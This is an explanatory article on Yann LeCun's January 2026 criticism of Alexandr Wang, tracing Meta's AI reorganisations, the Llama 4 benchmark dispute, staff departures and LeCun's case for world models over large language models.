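# Yann LeCun's criticism of Alexandr Wang as Meta's chief AI officer

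## How Alexandr Wang came to run AI at Meta

In a Financial Times interview published on 2 January 2026, the computer scientist Yann LeCun called Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, "young" and "inexperienced" in research. LeCun, who had just left Meta after twelve years, predicted that many more people would leave its AI organisation. Wang had joined Meta in June 2025 from a company that prepares training data for AI models.

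### Two careers

LeCun, born near Paris in 1960, worked on neural networks (programs that learn from examples by adjusting many internal weights) when most of the field thought them impractical. At Bell Labs, which he joined in 1988, he developed the convolutional network, which looks for the same small patterns in every part of an image. The company NCR built his handwriting reader into its bank machines, and the system at one point processed 10% to 20% of all cheques in the United States (Smith, 2025, *The rise of Yann LeCun*). Facebook hired him in December 2013 to found the research laboratory now called Fundamental AI Research, or FAIR. He kept his chair at New York University while working there, and later held the title of chief AI scientist. In 2019 he received the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

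Wang was born in 1997 and grew up in Los Alamos, New Mexico. In 2016, at 19, he founded Scale AI with Lucy Guo while studying at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to O'Brien (2025) in *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*. That summer they received backing from Y Combinator, a start-up incubator then run by Sam Altman, who now heads OpenAI. Wang dropped out to run the company, and Guo left it in 2018. Wang became, for a while, the youngest self-made billionaire in the world (Fortune, 2025).

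Scale's business was data labelling, which means paying people to annotate or write the examples that AI models learn from. For self-driving cars, a worker would draw a box around each pedestrian or dog in a street photograph. During training, the model predicts where the pedestrian is, and software measures how far the prediction is from the worker's box and adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error. Large language models (LLMs), which power chatbots such as ChatGPT, created a second market. They first learn to predict text from huge amounts of unlabelled writing, then learn to act as assistants, partly from answers that people have written or ranked. Scale sold this kind of work to OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Global Finance put Scale's workforce at more than 100,000 contractors and mentioned several lawsuits alleging exploitative conditions.

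None of this amounts to building a model. "Scale doesn't make AI models", Fortune (2025) wrote when Meta hired Wang. Researchers who build models choose the internal design, the mixture of text and images to train on, and the order of the training stages. They also decide which of the examples supplied by labelling companies to use. When Meta trained its Llama 4 models, its researchers discarded more than half of the examples they had collected for one late stage of training because they judged them too easy, and for the largest model they discarded 95%. Scale did also test its customers' models, and *Meta Befriends Scale AI*, a 2025 news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, credited Wang with expertise in training and evaluating models. But he had never run a laboratory that trained a leading model, and LeCun's complaint is based on that lack of experience.

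### FAIR, the GenAI organisation and Llama 4

Before Wang arrived, Meta had two AI groups. FAIR did long-term research, published much of it, and under LeCun's influence explored well beyond language models. LeCun doubted that LLMs could ever reach human-level intelligence. In 2024 he told a French technology conference that reasoning, planning and understanding the physical world were things they "basically cannot do" or could do only superficially. The other group, GenAI, was led by Ahmad Al-Dahle and built the later Llama models, which Meta let anyone download and used in its own chatbot.

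By the spring of 2025, FAIR had lost many of its people. Former employees told Fortune that it was "dying a slow death" as Meta favoured commercial teams. LeCun rejected this in April. Goldman (2025) reports in *Meta’s ‘superintelligence’ effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* that he called the departures, including that of FAIR's head Joelle Pineau, a "new beginning". FAIR had produced the first Llama model in 2023, and more than half of the people who wrote the model's paper left Meta within months of its publication, according to Smith.

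The GenAI organisation released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. Anyone could download two of the models, Scout and Maverick, while a third, far larger one, Behemoth, was still in training. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), called Maverick the best model in its class for handling text and images together, and cited as part of the evidence a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version".

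LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, is a public leaderboard that ranks models by popular vote. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings, and a model with a 100-point lead over another should beat it about 64% of the time. Meta placed second with a score of 1417, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The model that earned this score was not the one Meta had released. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the tested model's contests, which showed that it tended to write long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. When the site corrected statistically for length and formatting, the model fell from second place to fifth. The released version of Maverick then came 32nd in the same voting, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena changed its rules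 and wrote in a statement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced on his blog, that "Meta should have made it clearer" that the tested version was customised.

Meta had some defence. It had put the word "experimental" in the model's name, and even Heise's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* acknowledged that no rule expressly forbade a customised entry. LMArena had also allowed a practice that was arguably worse. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined records of about two million votes and found that a few favoured companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score they liked. Meta had tested 27 in a single month before Llama 4. Even if all 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, the best score would be, on average, about two standard deviations above the true value. Most of the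 researchers work for Cohere, a competitor with models on the same leaderboard, which they disclose. Their finding concerns what the rules made possible and doesn't establish how Meta picked the version it advertised.

Maverick dropped from second to 32nd on LMArena, but The Decoder pointed out that the scores there lie close together and that some well-regarded Anthropic models also ranked low. On an index that the firm Artificial Analysis computes from several standard tests, Maverick scored 49, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a little behind DeepSeek's V3, at 53. The research group Epoch AI, in its page on *Llama 4 Maverick*, ranks it 15th of the 101 models it was tracking at the time. The Llama 4 models did much worse on long documents. Meta had advertised that Scout could take in 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), but in a test of understanding stories of 120,000 tokens, Scout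 got 15.6% right and Maverick 28.1%, against 90.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta also had no "reasoning" model, one that works through a problem at length before answering, although its main rivals did, and it kept delaying Behemoth.

A worse accusation, that Meta had trained Llama 4 on the questions used to test it, spread online from an anonymous post whose writer claimed to have resigned over the matter. Neowin's *Meta pushes back on Llama 4 benchmark cheating allegations* reports that Al-Dahle called this "simply not true" and said Meta "would never do that". He blamed the model's uneven quality on hasty installation by the services offering it. The accusation remained a rumour, though LeCun said in January 2026 that the results had been "fudged".

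### The call and the purchase

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, later described the weeks after Llama 4 as the scariest moment of the whole effort. He had believed the company was on track. In a September 2026 interview, summarised by 龙玥 in *扎克伯格谈Muse* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, he blamed the failure on how he had built the team. He had organised it like the groups behind Instagram's recommendations or Meta's advertising, with hundreds or thousands of people working in parallel, when training a language model called for a small group working closely together. A Meta executive interviewed by Big Technology gave a more technical explanation, saying the company had stopped doing the exploratory work that other laboratories kept up and so had fallen behind on reasoning and newer model designs. The two accounts are broadly compatible, but Zuckerberg's shaped what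 he did next.

In April 2025 Zuckerberg began asking outsiders for advice. Wang was in a staff meeting at Scale when Zuckerberg messaged him on WhatsApp to ask whether he had time for a call. They talked for about 44 minutes, as Zuckerberg remembered it, and two days later Wang sent him a long memo on what he would do in Zuckerberg's place. *A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) takes this account from a podcast on which both men appeared together in October 2026. The memo's first principle was that a laboratory doesn't need many people, and that "talent density", the share of them who are exceptional, matters most. The second was a willingness to start from scratch.

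Zuckerberg said he lacked someone who could recruit the best researchers from other laboratories. He had admired Wang as an entrepreneur for years, and Meta was already an investor in Scale and a customer. Bloomberg's *Meta Taps Scale’s `AI Whisperer’ Wang to Speed AI Turnaround* (2025) describes Wang as such a keen networker that Altman, his former roommate, jokingly told him to tone it down.

Zuckerberg gave this account in hindsight, when Meta had a popular new product to promote, so it would be reasonable to discount it. But in his staff memo of June 2025 he was already describing a "small talent-dense effort" to build the next models, which supports his central point. It therefore seems fair to believe that he hired Wang to assemble and lead a team of researchers, and did not expect him to be the best researcher on it.

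Wang was not the only option that Meta pursued. It had also approached Safe Superintelligence, the company of OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the search company Perplexity, and both turned it down. With Scale things went fast. Wang has said that the deal took five or six weeks from the first call, in a podcast interview that appears in Chinese in Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). (If the call was in April, the announcement came at least six weeks later, so he was either rounding down or counting to the handshake.)

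On 12 June 2025 Meta announced that it would pay $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale, valuing the company at more than $29 billion. Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, and Jason Droege, its chief strategy officer, became interim chief executive. Only a small number of Scale's roughly 1,500 employees were to follow Wang to Meta, according to Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025). Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all recently hired the heads of AI start-ups through similar deals, which are harder for competition authorities to block because they stop short of a takeover. Judging by those deals, Meta probably wanted mainly Wang himself, since it could have kept buying labelled data as a customer.

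### Meta Superintelligence Labs

In a memo to staff on 30 June 2025, which Fortune (2025) printed in full, Zuckerberg announced that all of Meta's AI groups would form one division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), named after hypothetical AI that would surpass human abilities. MSL took in FAIR and the teams working on Llama and AI products. It also included a new laboratory for the next generation of models, which became known as TBD Lab. This small group, staffed largely by recruits from rival companies, trains Meta's largest models. The memo listed eleven such recruits, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Meta planned to continue work on Llama for the time being, with versions 4.1 and 4.2, while TBD Lab tried to reach the frontier "in the next year or so".

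Wang became head of the whole division and chief AI officer, a new post. Zuckerberg called him "the most impressive founder of his generation". Nat Friedman, the former head of the software platform GitHub and an investor in Scale, joined to run AI products and applied research. LeCun remained chief AI scientist. In July Meta gave the similar-sounding title of chief scientist for the new effort to Shengjia Zhao, one of the recruits from OpenAI. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), Zuckerberg presented Wang, Friedman and Zhao to investors as the leaders of MSL, without mentioning LeCun.

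Goldman (2025) questioned Wang's background on the first day, in *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta’s entire AI org in a risky, multibillion-dollar bet*. She wrote that Meta had chosen "someone who is not a computer scientist" to lead all its AI work, and that this might not go over well with the company's many scientists and PhDs, many of whom had already left. Three weeks earlier, when the plan first became public, she had called it "far from a slam dunk". She was predicting how researchers might react, before Wang had led them, and she named none who objected. In the earlier article, she also wondered whether LeCun would be sidelined in Meta's research. He had reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer, but under the new structure he reported to Wang.

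## LeCun's last months at Meta, June to December 2025

LeCun stepped down as director of FAIR in 2018, long before Wang arrived, and became chief AI scientist. Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, directed the laboratory from 2023. On 1 April 2025 she announced that she would leave at the end of May, after eight years at Meta. Fortune's *Meta AI research division boss, face of company’s ‘open-source’ approach* (2025) quotes her as writing that it was time "to create space for others to pursue the work". She announced her departure ten weeks before Meta announced the Scale deal, so Wang can't have been the reason.

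### A new reporting line

In the spring of 2025 LeCun still worked under Chris Cox, a longtime lieutenant of Zuckerberg's, who tried to reorganise Meta's AI teams before Zuckerberg did. Cox told staff on 27 May that Meta would have an AI products team under Connor Hayes and an AGI Foundations unit under Ahmad Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel, according to Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025). AGI Foundations, named for artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people), took charge of the Llama models. Five weeks later Zuckerberg created MSL and put both teams, along with FAIR, under Wang.

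From then on LeCun, who turned 65 that July, reported to Wang, who was 28. LeCun remained chief scientist of FAIR, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg's Kurt Wagner. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) was mainly about the promotion of Shengjia Zhao, who would also report to Wang. Zhao had helped create ChatGPT and had worked on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. As Meta's second chief scientist, he was responsible for the large language models that LeCun considered a dead end.

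Zhao may have got the title because he nearly left. The Financial Times reported in August, citing four people, that he had threatened to return to OpenAI and had even signed the paperwork, and that Meta responded by giving him the title. The Decoder's *Meta's superintelligence hires left for OpenAI after only a few weeks* (2025) also reports the reply of Meta spokesman Andy Stone, who said Zhao had co-founded the laboratory and led its science from the start. Zuckerberg had written in July that Meta was formalising a role Zhao already held. Both accounts can be true if Zhao was already doing the job but got the title only after he threatened to leave.

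### The August reorganisation

On 19 August 2025 Wang told staff that MSL would have four groups. Huang had already reported the plan in *Meta Plans Fourth Restructuring of AI Efforts in Six Months* for the technology news site The Information. Wang would lead TBD Lab. According to Built In's *Meta Is Shaking Up Its AI Division Again. Now What?*, FAIR would continue long-term research, with Rob Fergus as director and LeCun as chief scientist. Nat Friedman would run products and applied research, and a fourth group would run the computing infrastructure that all the others needed. Meta dissolved AGI Foundations, whose work on Llama 4 had drawn criticism from executives.

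Wang gave speed as his reason for the reorganisation. In an email quoted by Goldman (2025) in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, he admitted that reorganisations can be disruptive but promised "more velocity over the long term". Outside analysts were fairly relaxed about the change. Mike Proulx of the research firm Forrester told Goldman that constant changes of direction were normal in a technology race. Daniel Newman of the Futurum Group expected the new team to need some time to settle before it could produce competitive models.

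The Wall Street Journal, in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, described FAIR as "largely untouched", but Wang's memo narrowed its purpose. According to The Decoder's summary of the plan, FAIR's ideas were to feed into the training of larger models. All four groups were also to work closely together. This presumably made it harder for researchers to defend ideas with no obvious use in a language model.

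Wang's authority over FAIR was mostly administrative. During a hiring freeze that August, he had to approve any exception, and nobody in MSL could move between teams. In October he announced job cuts that affected FAIR. There is much less evidence that he chose its projects or judged its results. That was the job of Fergus and LeCun, and Wang was busy with TBD Lab. He seems to have controlled FAIR's size and purpose, as an executive controls a department's, which can change a laboratory a good deal even if the executive doesn't review its research.

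### Who left in the summer

At least eight people left MSL in its first two months, according to *Turnover Hits Meta's New AI Division as Early Hires Exit* (Morris, 2025). Some were veterans who had helped build Meta's AI infrastructure. The engineers Bert Maher and Tony Liu were among the long-serving staff who left that summer. Chaya Nayak, who had led generative AI efforts at Meta for years, moved to OpenAI.

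It is hard to say how many of the veterans left because of Wang. At least three members of AGI Foundations announced their departures around 15 August, according to the Wall Street Journal. That was a vesting date, when employees receive shares the company has promised them. Someone who had decided to leave in April, after Llama 4, would have had a good financial reason to wait until then. Meta was also dissolving AGI Foundations.

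Zuckerberg had hired Wang to recruit, but Meta soon lost two recruits, Ethan Knight and Avi Verma, to OpenAI, where both had worked before. Knight had come to TBD Lab from Elon Musk's company xAI and left within weeks. WIRED reported that both men had spent less than a month at Meta, but according to Morris, Verma withdrew before his start date.

News reports often grouped Rishabh Agarwal with these two, but he had joined Meta in April, before Wang, and moved to the superintelligence team later. When he left in August, he praised the "talent and compute density" there and said he felt drawn to "a different kind of risk". None of the three publicly blamed Wang. A Meta spokesman, Dave Arnold, said only Knight had belonged to TBD Lab. The Decoder called this hair-splitting, but the distinction matters a little because Wang had built that group himself.

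By mid-August Meta had hired more than 50 researchers and engineers for the new effort, including more than 20 from OpenAI and at least 13 from Google. Knight and Verma made up at most 4% of these hires. Still, people rarely leave some of the highest-paid jobs in the industry so soon, and Zhao's near-departure suggests that Meta came close to a much more serious loss.

The hiring freeze began in mid-August. Meta called it "basic organizational planning", and Stone said that the company had paused only some hiring (Sofia, 2025, *Meta Says Temporarily Paused Some Hiring at AI Unit for Planning*). Investors were then getting nervous about the cost of AI. On 18 August, Morgan Stanley analysts warned that share-based pay for recruits might dilute shareholders' value without any clear gain in innovation. But Meta's explanation is plausible, because Wang announced the reorganisation the week after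 the freeze began and TBD Lab was hiring again by October. One of its new members was Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, who had turned down an offer worth as much as $1.5 billion in the summer.

### Limits on publishing

FAIR worked much like a university department, but in the weeks before October 2025 Meta added another internal review that its researchers had to pass before publishing. Six people told The Information, which broke the story, that some FAIR members saw this as a restriction on their previous freedom. Meta was also pushing FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research that could help competitors.

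The change upset LeCun enough that in September he wondered aloud to colleagues whether he should resign as FAIR's chief scientist, two of these people said. Zhao's new title was part of the reason, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. The new recruits' pay also caused resentment. Sherwood News' *Tension emerges between Meta's AI teams* noted that some had packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars. They worked in the same division as FAIR's researchers.

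In a statement reproduced in heise online's *FAIR*, Meta denied that it had stopped anyone from publishing and called research one of the main pillars of MSL. This doesn't answer the complaint, because a review can delay a paper, or persuade its writers to leave out the useful part, without anyone forbidding publication. Other coverage drew on The Information's reporting, so the story depends on one newsroom and its six unnamed sources. Six is a respectable number, though, and Meta did not deny that the review existed. It is unclear whether Wang ordered it. Zuckerberg had his own reasons for wanting FAIR to be more useful to Meta, and former employees had complained of a shift towards commercial work before Wang was hired.

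### The October job cuts

On 22 October 2025 Wang told staff that MSL would cut roughly 600 of its several thousand positions. The cuts affected FAIR, the product teams and infrastructure, but not TBD Lab, where many of the highly paid recruits worked. Axios first reported the cuts in *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025), and Meta confirmed them the same day, according to an Associated Press article carried by ClickOrlando (2025). Wang called those affected "a talented group of individuals" and encouraged them to apply for other jobs at Meta. The company expected most of them to find one, so the number who left Meta was probably well below 600.

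Wang's main argument was that a smaller organisation decides faster. "Fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", he wrote, and each person would be "more load-bearing". A team of ten has 45 pairs of people who might need to talk, and a team of eight has 28, so removing a fifth of the people removes more than a third of the possible conversations. The argument also fits the "talent density" that Wang had urged on Zuckerberg in the spring.

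The argument suits a group building one product together better than it suits FAIR, where researchers worked on many separate questions and most didn't need anyone else's decision to carry on. Cutting their jobs would do little to speed up TBD Lab, although it would free money and computing power for it. Meta was still recruiting for TBD Lab that same week, so the cuts look at least as much like a transfer of resources between groups as an attempt to reduce bureaucracy.

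### Disputes among the executives

In August the Financial Times reported tension between Wang and Zuckerberg, who wanted to move faster towards superintelligence. Meta dismissed this as "manufactured tension without basis in fact". In December the newspaper reported that Wang had told associates that he found Zuckerberg's close management "suffocating" and that it was slowing the work down, according to a summary by the Indian broadcaster NDTV. Some staff doubted Wang's credentials for the job, according to Futurism's account of the same report. LeCun made a similar complaint under his own name weeks later.

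The New York Times described a wider split that month. Tan (2025), in *Meta’s new AI superstars are chafing against the rest of the company*, reported that Zuckerberg had seated TBD Lab behind glass panels next to his own office to keep it away from the company's bureaucracy. An us-versus-them mood had developed between the recruits and Meta's older executives. According to Slashdot's summary of the article, *Meta's New AI Superstars Are Chafing Against the Rest of the Company*, Wang privately told people in meetings that autumn that he disagreed with Cox and with Andrew Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Cox wanted to use data from Facebook and Instagram to train Meta's new model, but Wang thought the team should catch up with OpenAI and Google before worrying about Meta's own products.

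These accounts come from unnamed people, some of whom presumably had a side in the disputes. If they are broadly right, they cast some doubt on the view that Wang turned Meta's research over to its product teams. In his dispute with Cox, at least, he wanted to build a better model before improving the advertising business. Wang also complained of a "suffocating" superior, so he probably did not make the largest decisions alone, which makes it harder to know whom to hold responsible for what happened to FAIR.

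### LeCun resigns

On 11 November 2025 the Financial Times reported that LeCun had told colleagues he would leave within months to found a company, and that he was in early talks to raise money for it. The company would work on world models, which predict how a situation will change, including as a result of actions. Such a model might learn from video what happens to a cup when someone pushes it towards the edge of a table. A machine using the model could compare the predicted results of several actions before choosing one. LeCun thinks LLMs can't do this sort of planning properly. Smith noted at the time that LeCun had said the approach might take about a decade to mature. That was a long time for Meta to wait, since it had just reorganised its AI work four times in six months.

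LeCun confirmed the news on 19 November, in a memo to colleagues and in posts on Facebook and Threads, and said he would stay until the end of the year. He wrote in the post quoted by Channels TV (2025) that he was founding the company to continue the research programme on "Advanced Machine Intelligence" he had pursued for several years with colleagues at Meta and elsewhere. He wanted systems that "understand the physical world" and have lasting memory, according to Engadget's *Meta's Chief AI Scientist is leaving the company after 12 years*. Both the programme and LeCun's disagreement with the industry over LLMs predated Wang's appointment.

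The tone was friendly. He thanked Zuckerberg and called FAIR his "proudest non-technical accomplishment", as reported in the BBC's *Why an AI 'godfather' is quitting Meta after 12 years*. He added that Meta would be a partner of the new company. He did not complain about Wang, the job cuts or the review of papers. SiliconANGLE's *Meta Chief AI Scientist Yann Lecun exits company* (2025) noted that he had not said publicly whether the turmoil at Meta had contributed to his departure.

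His silence on that point is weak evidence either way. He was still a Meta employee, and according to Bloomberg's *Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup* (2025), the two sides were still settling the details of the partnership, so he had good reason to be polite. The reported talk of quitting in September suggests that the changes at FAIR did bother him. But the scientific reason was also real. Meta was putting most of its money and its best-paid people into LLMs, and LeCun wanted to spend the next decade on something else. He might well have left over that even if he had still been reporting to Cox.

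## What LeCun told the Financial Times in January 2026

In his November farewell, LeCun thanked Zuckerberg but did not mention Wang. He was much blunter over lunch with Melissa Heikkilä of the Financial Times, which published her interview on 2 January 2026 as "LeCun: 'Intelligence really is about learning'". Language Log's *Chomsky and the origins of AI research* (2026) reproduces the subheading, which lists leaving Meta, the limits of large language models and his new start-up as topics. LeCun discussed Wang while explaining why he left.

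The headline refers to a debate between the linguist Noam Chomsky and the psychologist Jean Piaget, which LeCun read as a student. Chomsky argued that people have an inborn capacity for language, while Piaget argued that they learn most of it. LeCun sided with Piaget and went further, saying "we learn everything". He objects to Meta's models partly because of what they learn from.

### Wang's experience

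Most news reports quoted the words "young" and "inexperienced" on their own. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* also includes LeCun's explanation. LeCun said of Wang, "He learns fast, he knows what he doesn't know", but said he had "no experience with research or how you practice research", or with "what would be attractive or repulsive to a researcher".

LeCun was therefore calling Wang inexperienced specifically in research. Wang had run Scale for nine years and sold its services to most of the leading AI laboratories, but he hadn't done the work of picking a question that nobody has answered, deciding which experiments might answer it, and judging when to give up. This is a fair description of his career, even allowing for Scale's work on testing models, which is closer to research than labelling is.

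The part about what attracts or repels a researcher is a criticism of Wang as a manager. People who have worked in a laboratory know from experience how much researchers care about publishing, choosing their own problems and getting enough computing power. LeCun may have been thinking of FAIR, where Meta had just upset him by adding a review of papers. But this claim is harder to establish than the one about Wang's career. A manager can also learn what researchers want by asking them or by selling to them for years. Meta recruited dozens of researchers soon after Wang arrived, but it paid some of them so lavishly that their arrival doesn't prove much about how well he understands researchers. Whether they stayed once they had the money would be better evidence.

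LeCun's praise was brief but important, because he said that Wang knew the limits of his knowledge. An inexperienced manager does the most damage by overruling specialists on matters he wrongly thinks he understands. Wang also had Shengjia Zhao, an experienced researcher, as his chief scientist. None of the reports quotes LeCun as saying that Wang should not have the job or that he couldn't grow into it.

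The word "young" is the weakest part of LeCun's criticism. LeCun was 27 or 28 when he joined Bell Labs in 1988 and began the work that made him famous, and Wang joined Meta at 28. LeCun was already a trained researcher at that age, so the difference between them is experience.

### Llama 4 and the people who would leave

LeCun made his prediction about departures while discussing Llama 4. "Results were fudged a little bit", he said, explaining that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. His account is consistent with what was already public: Meta had advertised a leaderboard score earned by a customised version of Maverick. It does not support the more serious rumour that Meta had trained the models on test questions.

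An admission from Meta's own chief AI scientist carries some weight, but he probably did not see the testing himself. In a post on X on 27 November 2025, summarised in the trade site Blockchain News' *Yann LeCun Clarifies Meta’s Llama 1–4 Ownership and Llama 2 Open-Source Role*, LeCun wrote that he had not worked directly on any Llama model. About a dozen researchers at FAIR in Paris built the first one, and the GenAI organisation built the next three. His main contribution was to argue that Meta should let anyone download Llama 2. He added that since 2018 he had concentrated on learning from video, world models and planning. He was therefore describing the conduct of colleagues in another group, and he had an interest in making clear that Llama 4 was not his work.

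LeCun told Heikkilä that it failed because the product teams chose things that were "essentially safe and proved" when they should have used FAIR's "a lot of new ideas and really cool stuff". "When you do this, you fall behind," he said. The Meta executive who spoke to Big Technology also blamed a lack of exploratory work. The people LeCun was criticising had made their choices before Wang joined the company.

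As a result, LeCun said, Zuckerberg was "really upset", "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved" and "basically sidelined the entire GenAI organization". LeCun added that "a lot of people have left" and "a lot of people who haven't yet left will leave".

The Decoder and Small's *Ex-Meta AI Chief Slams New Boss as 'Young' and 'Inexperienced'* (2026) both place this prediction straight after the remark about the GenAI organisation, so it most naturally refers to the people who worked there. They had lost Zuckerberg's confidence, and LeCun expected many of them to look for work elsewhere. He attributed this to Zuckerberg's reaction to a model released two months before Wang joined Meta.

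The subheading of Small's article connects the prediction to Wang, but this is an inference from two separate remarks, and the reports don't quote LeCun making it. The inference has some basis. Wang ran the division that absorbed the GenAI organisation, and his August reorganisation broke up the unit that had inherited Llama. If he really didn't know what repels researchers, he might well have driven some of them away.

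LeCun was also cautious about the researchers Meta had recruited from its rivals with offers as high as $100 million. "The future will say whether that was a good idea or not", he said. He did not predict here that Wang's new team would fall apart, which suggests he did not expect it to.

LeCun gave no number or deadline for his prediction. The GenAI organisation no longer existed as a separate group by January 2026, so a test of the prediction would count people who belonged to it when Meta released Llama 4 and still worked at Meta when the interview appeared. If, say, a third of them had left the company by the end of 2026, it would be reasonable to call that "a lot". Moves to other teams at Meta would not count, nor would departures of FAIR researchers or recruits from OpenAI.

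If the prediction covered everyone in Meta's AI division, it was almost certain to come true. MSL had several thousand positions. If it employed 3,000 people and lost 10% of them a year, which would be unremarkable for a technology company, 300 people would leave in 2026 regardless of who ran it.

Even a high rate of departures from the old GenAI organisation wouldn't show that Wang was responsible, because Meta had trouble keeping the people who built its language models long before he arrived, as Smith noted of the first Llama team. Stronger evidence would be that people were leaving faster than before June 2025 or faster than at rival laboratories, or that they named his leadership as their reason for leaving.

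### Reporting to Wang

Heikkilä asked LeCun what it was like to report to someone so much younger. LeCun's first answer was relaxed, as Landymore recounts it in *Mark Zuckerberg’s Former Top AI Scientist Reveals Exactly Why He Quit*. "The average age of a Facebook engineer at the time was 27", he said, and he was twice that. He must have meant December 2013, when he joined at 53. Zuckerberg, who hired him, was then 29, so LeCun was used to working for a much younger man.

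Heikkilä pointed out that those young engineers had not been telling him what to do. "Alex isn't telling me what to do either", LeCun replied. "You don't tell a researcher what to do", he added, "certainly" not "a researcher like me". Windows Central's *Former Chief AI Scientist calls Meta's Alexandr Wang "young and inexperienced"* also quotes the sentence about Alex. The Decoder omits it, so readers could more easily assume that Wang had tried to direct him. The present tense of "isn't telling" suggests that LeCun was still at Meta when he spoke.

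LeCun objected on principle to anyone choosing what a researcher works on, and he said that Wang had not done so. Ngo (2026), in *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*, understood him in the same way and noted that Wang was LeCun's direct superior only briefly. In this exchange LeCun did not object to reporting to Wang. A superior may approve a scientist's budget and assess his performance without choosing what he works on.

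Landymore thought the second answer revealed LeCun's true feelings, and wrote that LeCun "sneered" it. Landymore may be right about the tone, since "a researcher like me" is immodest. But the principle LeCun stated would apply equally to Chris Cox, his previous superior, or to a boss with a Turing Award, so the answer is very little evidence of how Wang treated him. It mainly shows how LeCun thinks companies should treat scientists.

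Few companies give researchers as much freedom as LeCun had enjoyed. He told Heikkilä that the early Facebook was a "tabula rasa with a carte blanche", where "money was clearly not going to be a problem". An executive can take away that kind of freedom without giving a scientist any instructions, for example by cutting his colleagues' jobs or restricting what they publish. By the end, LeCun found staying at Meta "politically difficult".

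His later account fits this explanation. At the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026, he told the journalist Steven Levy that Zuckerberg and Andrew Bosworth had both supported FAIR's work on world models. Then Zuckerberg created TBD Lab, which drew FAIR into its short-term goals, and there was talk of restricting publications. In this account, LeCun left because of these changes to his laboratory, which began with Zuckerberg's decision. According to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, LeCun insisted that he wasn't bitter and was still on good terms with both men.

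### Language models and world models

LeCun also disagreed with Wang's team about the science. He told Heikkilä that the people Meta had recruited were "completely LLM-pilled", internet slang for converted. At VivaTech he explained, "They took the pill, and now they're hypnotized." He considers LLMs a "dead end" on the way to superintelligence. Both criticisms extended beyond Wang, and three weeks after the interview LeCun called the whole AI industry "completely LLM-pilled" at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

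An LLM learns to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a text. It writes an answer by repeatedly picking a likely next piece and adding it to the text. A world model takes the present state *s* and a possible action *a* and estimates the next state, *s′* = *f*(*s*, *a*). A machine can plan several actions ahead by feeding each estimate back into the model. In a February 2025 talk, transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, LeCun described world models as "mental models of how the world works" that a system would learn from its senses, for example by watching video.

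His new company, AMI Labs, is building on V-JEPA, a design he created at Meta. V-JEPA learns by predicting missing parts of a video, using a more abstract description of the scene that is closer to the level of objects and concepts than to individual pixels. This lets it leave out details that are impossible to predict and rarely needed, such as how each leaf on a tree will move in the wind.

LeCun's main argument is that text is unusually easy to learn from. *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him as saying that LLMs have succeeded "because language is easy". He said they can pass the bar exam and write code, yet there are still no household robots and no cars that can drive themselves anywhere a person could. He also argued that nothing can plan properly unless it can predict the consequences of its actions.

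In July 2026 LeCun also argued that a four-year-old has learned more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot has from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). The comparison is suggestive, but much of what a child sees is repetitive, and children born blind learn to reason too, so the quantity of visual experience can't be the whole explanation.

Defenders of LLMs can accept that planning requires prediction. A model that has read millions of descriptions of falling cups can predict, in words, what will happen to the next one, and a reasoning model can work through several options before it answers. They and LeCun disagree about whether prediction learned mostly from text can become reliable enough, especially in the physical world. LeCun thought that AI needed a completely different approach to match the full range of human abilities. Demis Hassabis, who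 heads Google DeepMind, took a position in between at Davos. He thought that AI might need "one or two more breakthroughs", and gave it a 50% chance of matching those abilities within the decade.

A mathematical proof from 2026 counts against the broader versions of LeCun's view. In 2024, he said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that LLMs couldn't really reason and certainly couldn't plan (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*). At VivaTech he still described them as a means of spreading knowledge rather than creating it. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem about prime numbers. The proof is new knowledge, and it took a great deal of reasoning. Wang wrote on X that "superintelligence is arriving" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*).

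LeCun was unconvinced, and called an AI that still can't drive "une drôle de superintelligence", a funny sort of superintelligence. Imperatrice (2026) quotes him in French in *« La superintelligence est en train d’arriver »*. He was apparently answering Elon Musk, not Wang, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). A proof is a sequence of symbols, which he had long said LLMs handle well, so his narrower claim about the physical world still stands, but it has become much harder to maintain that the technology is a dead end.

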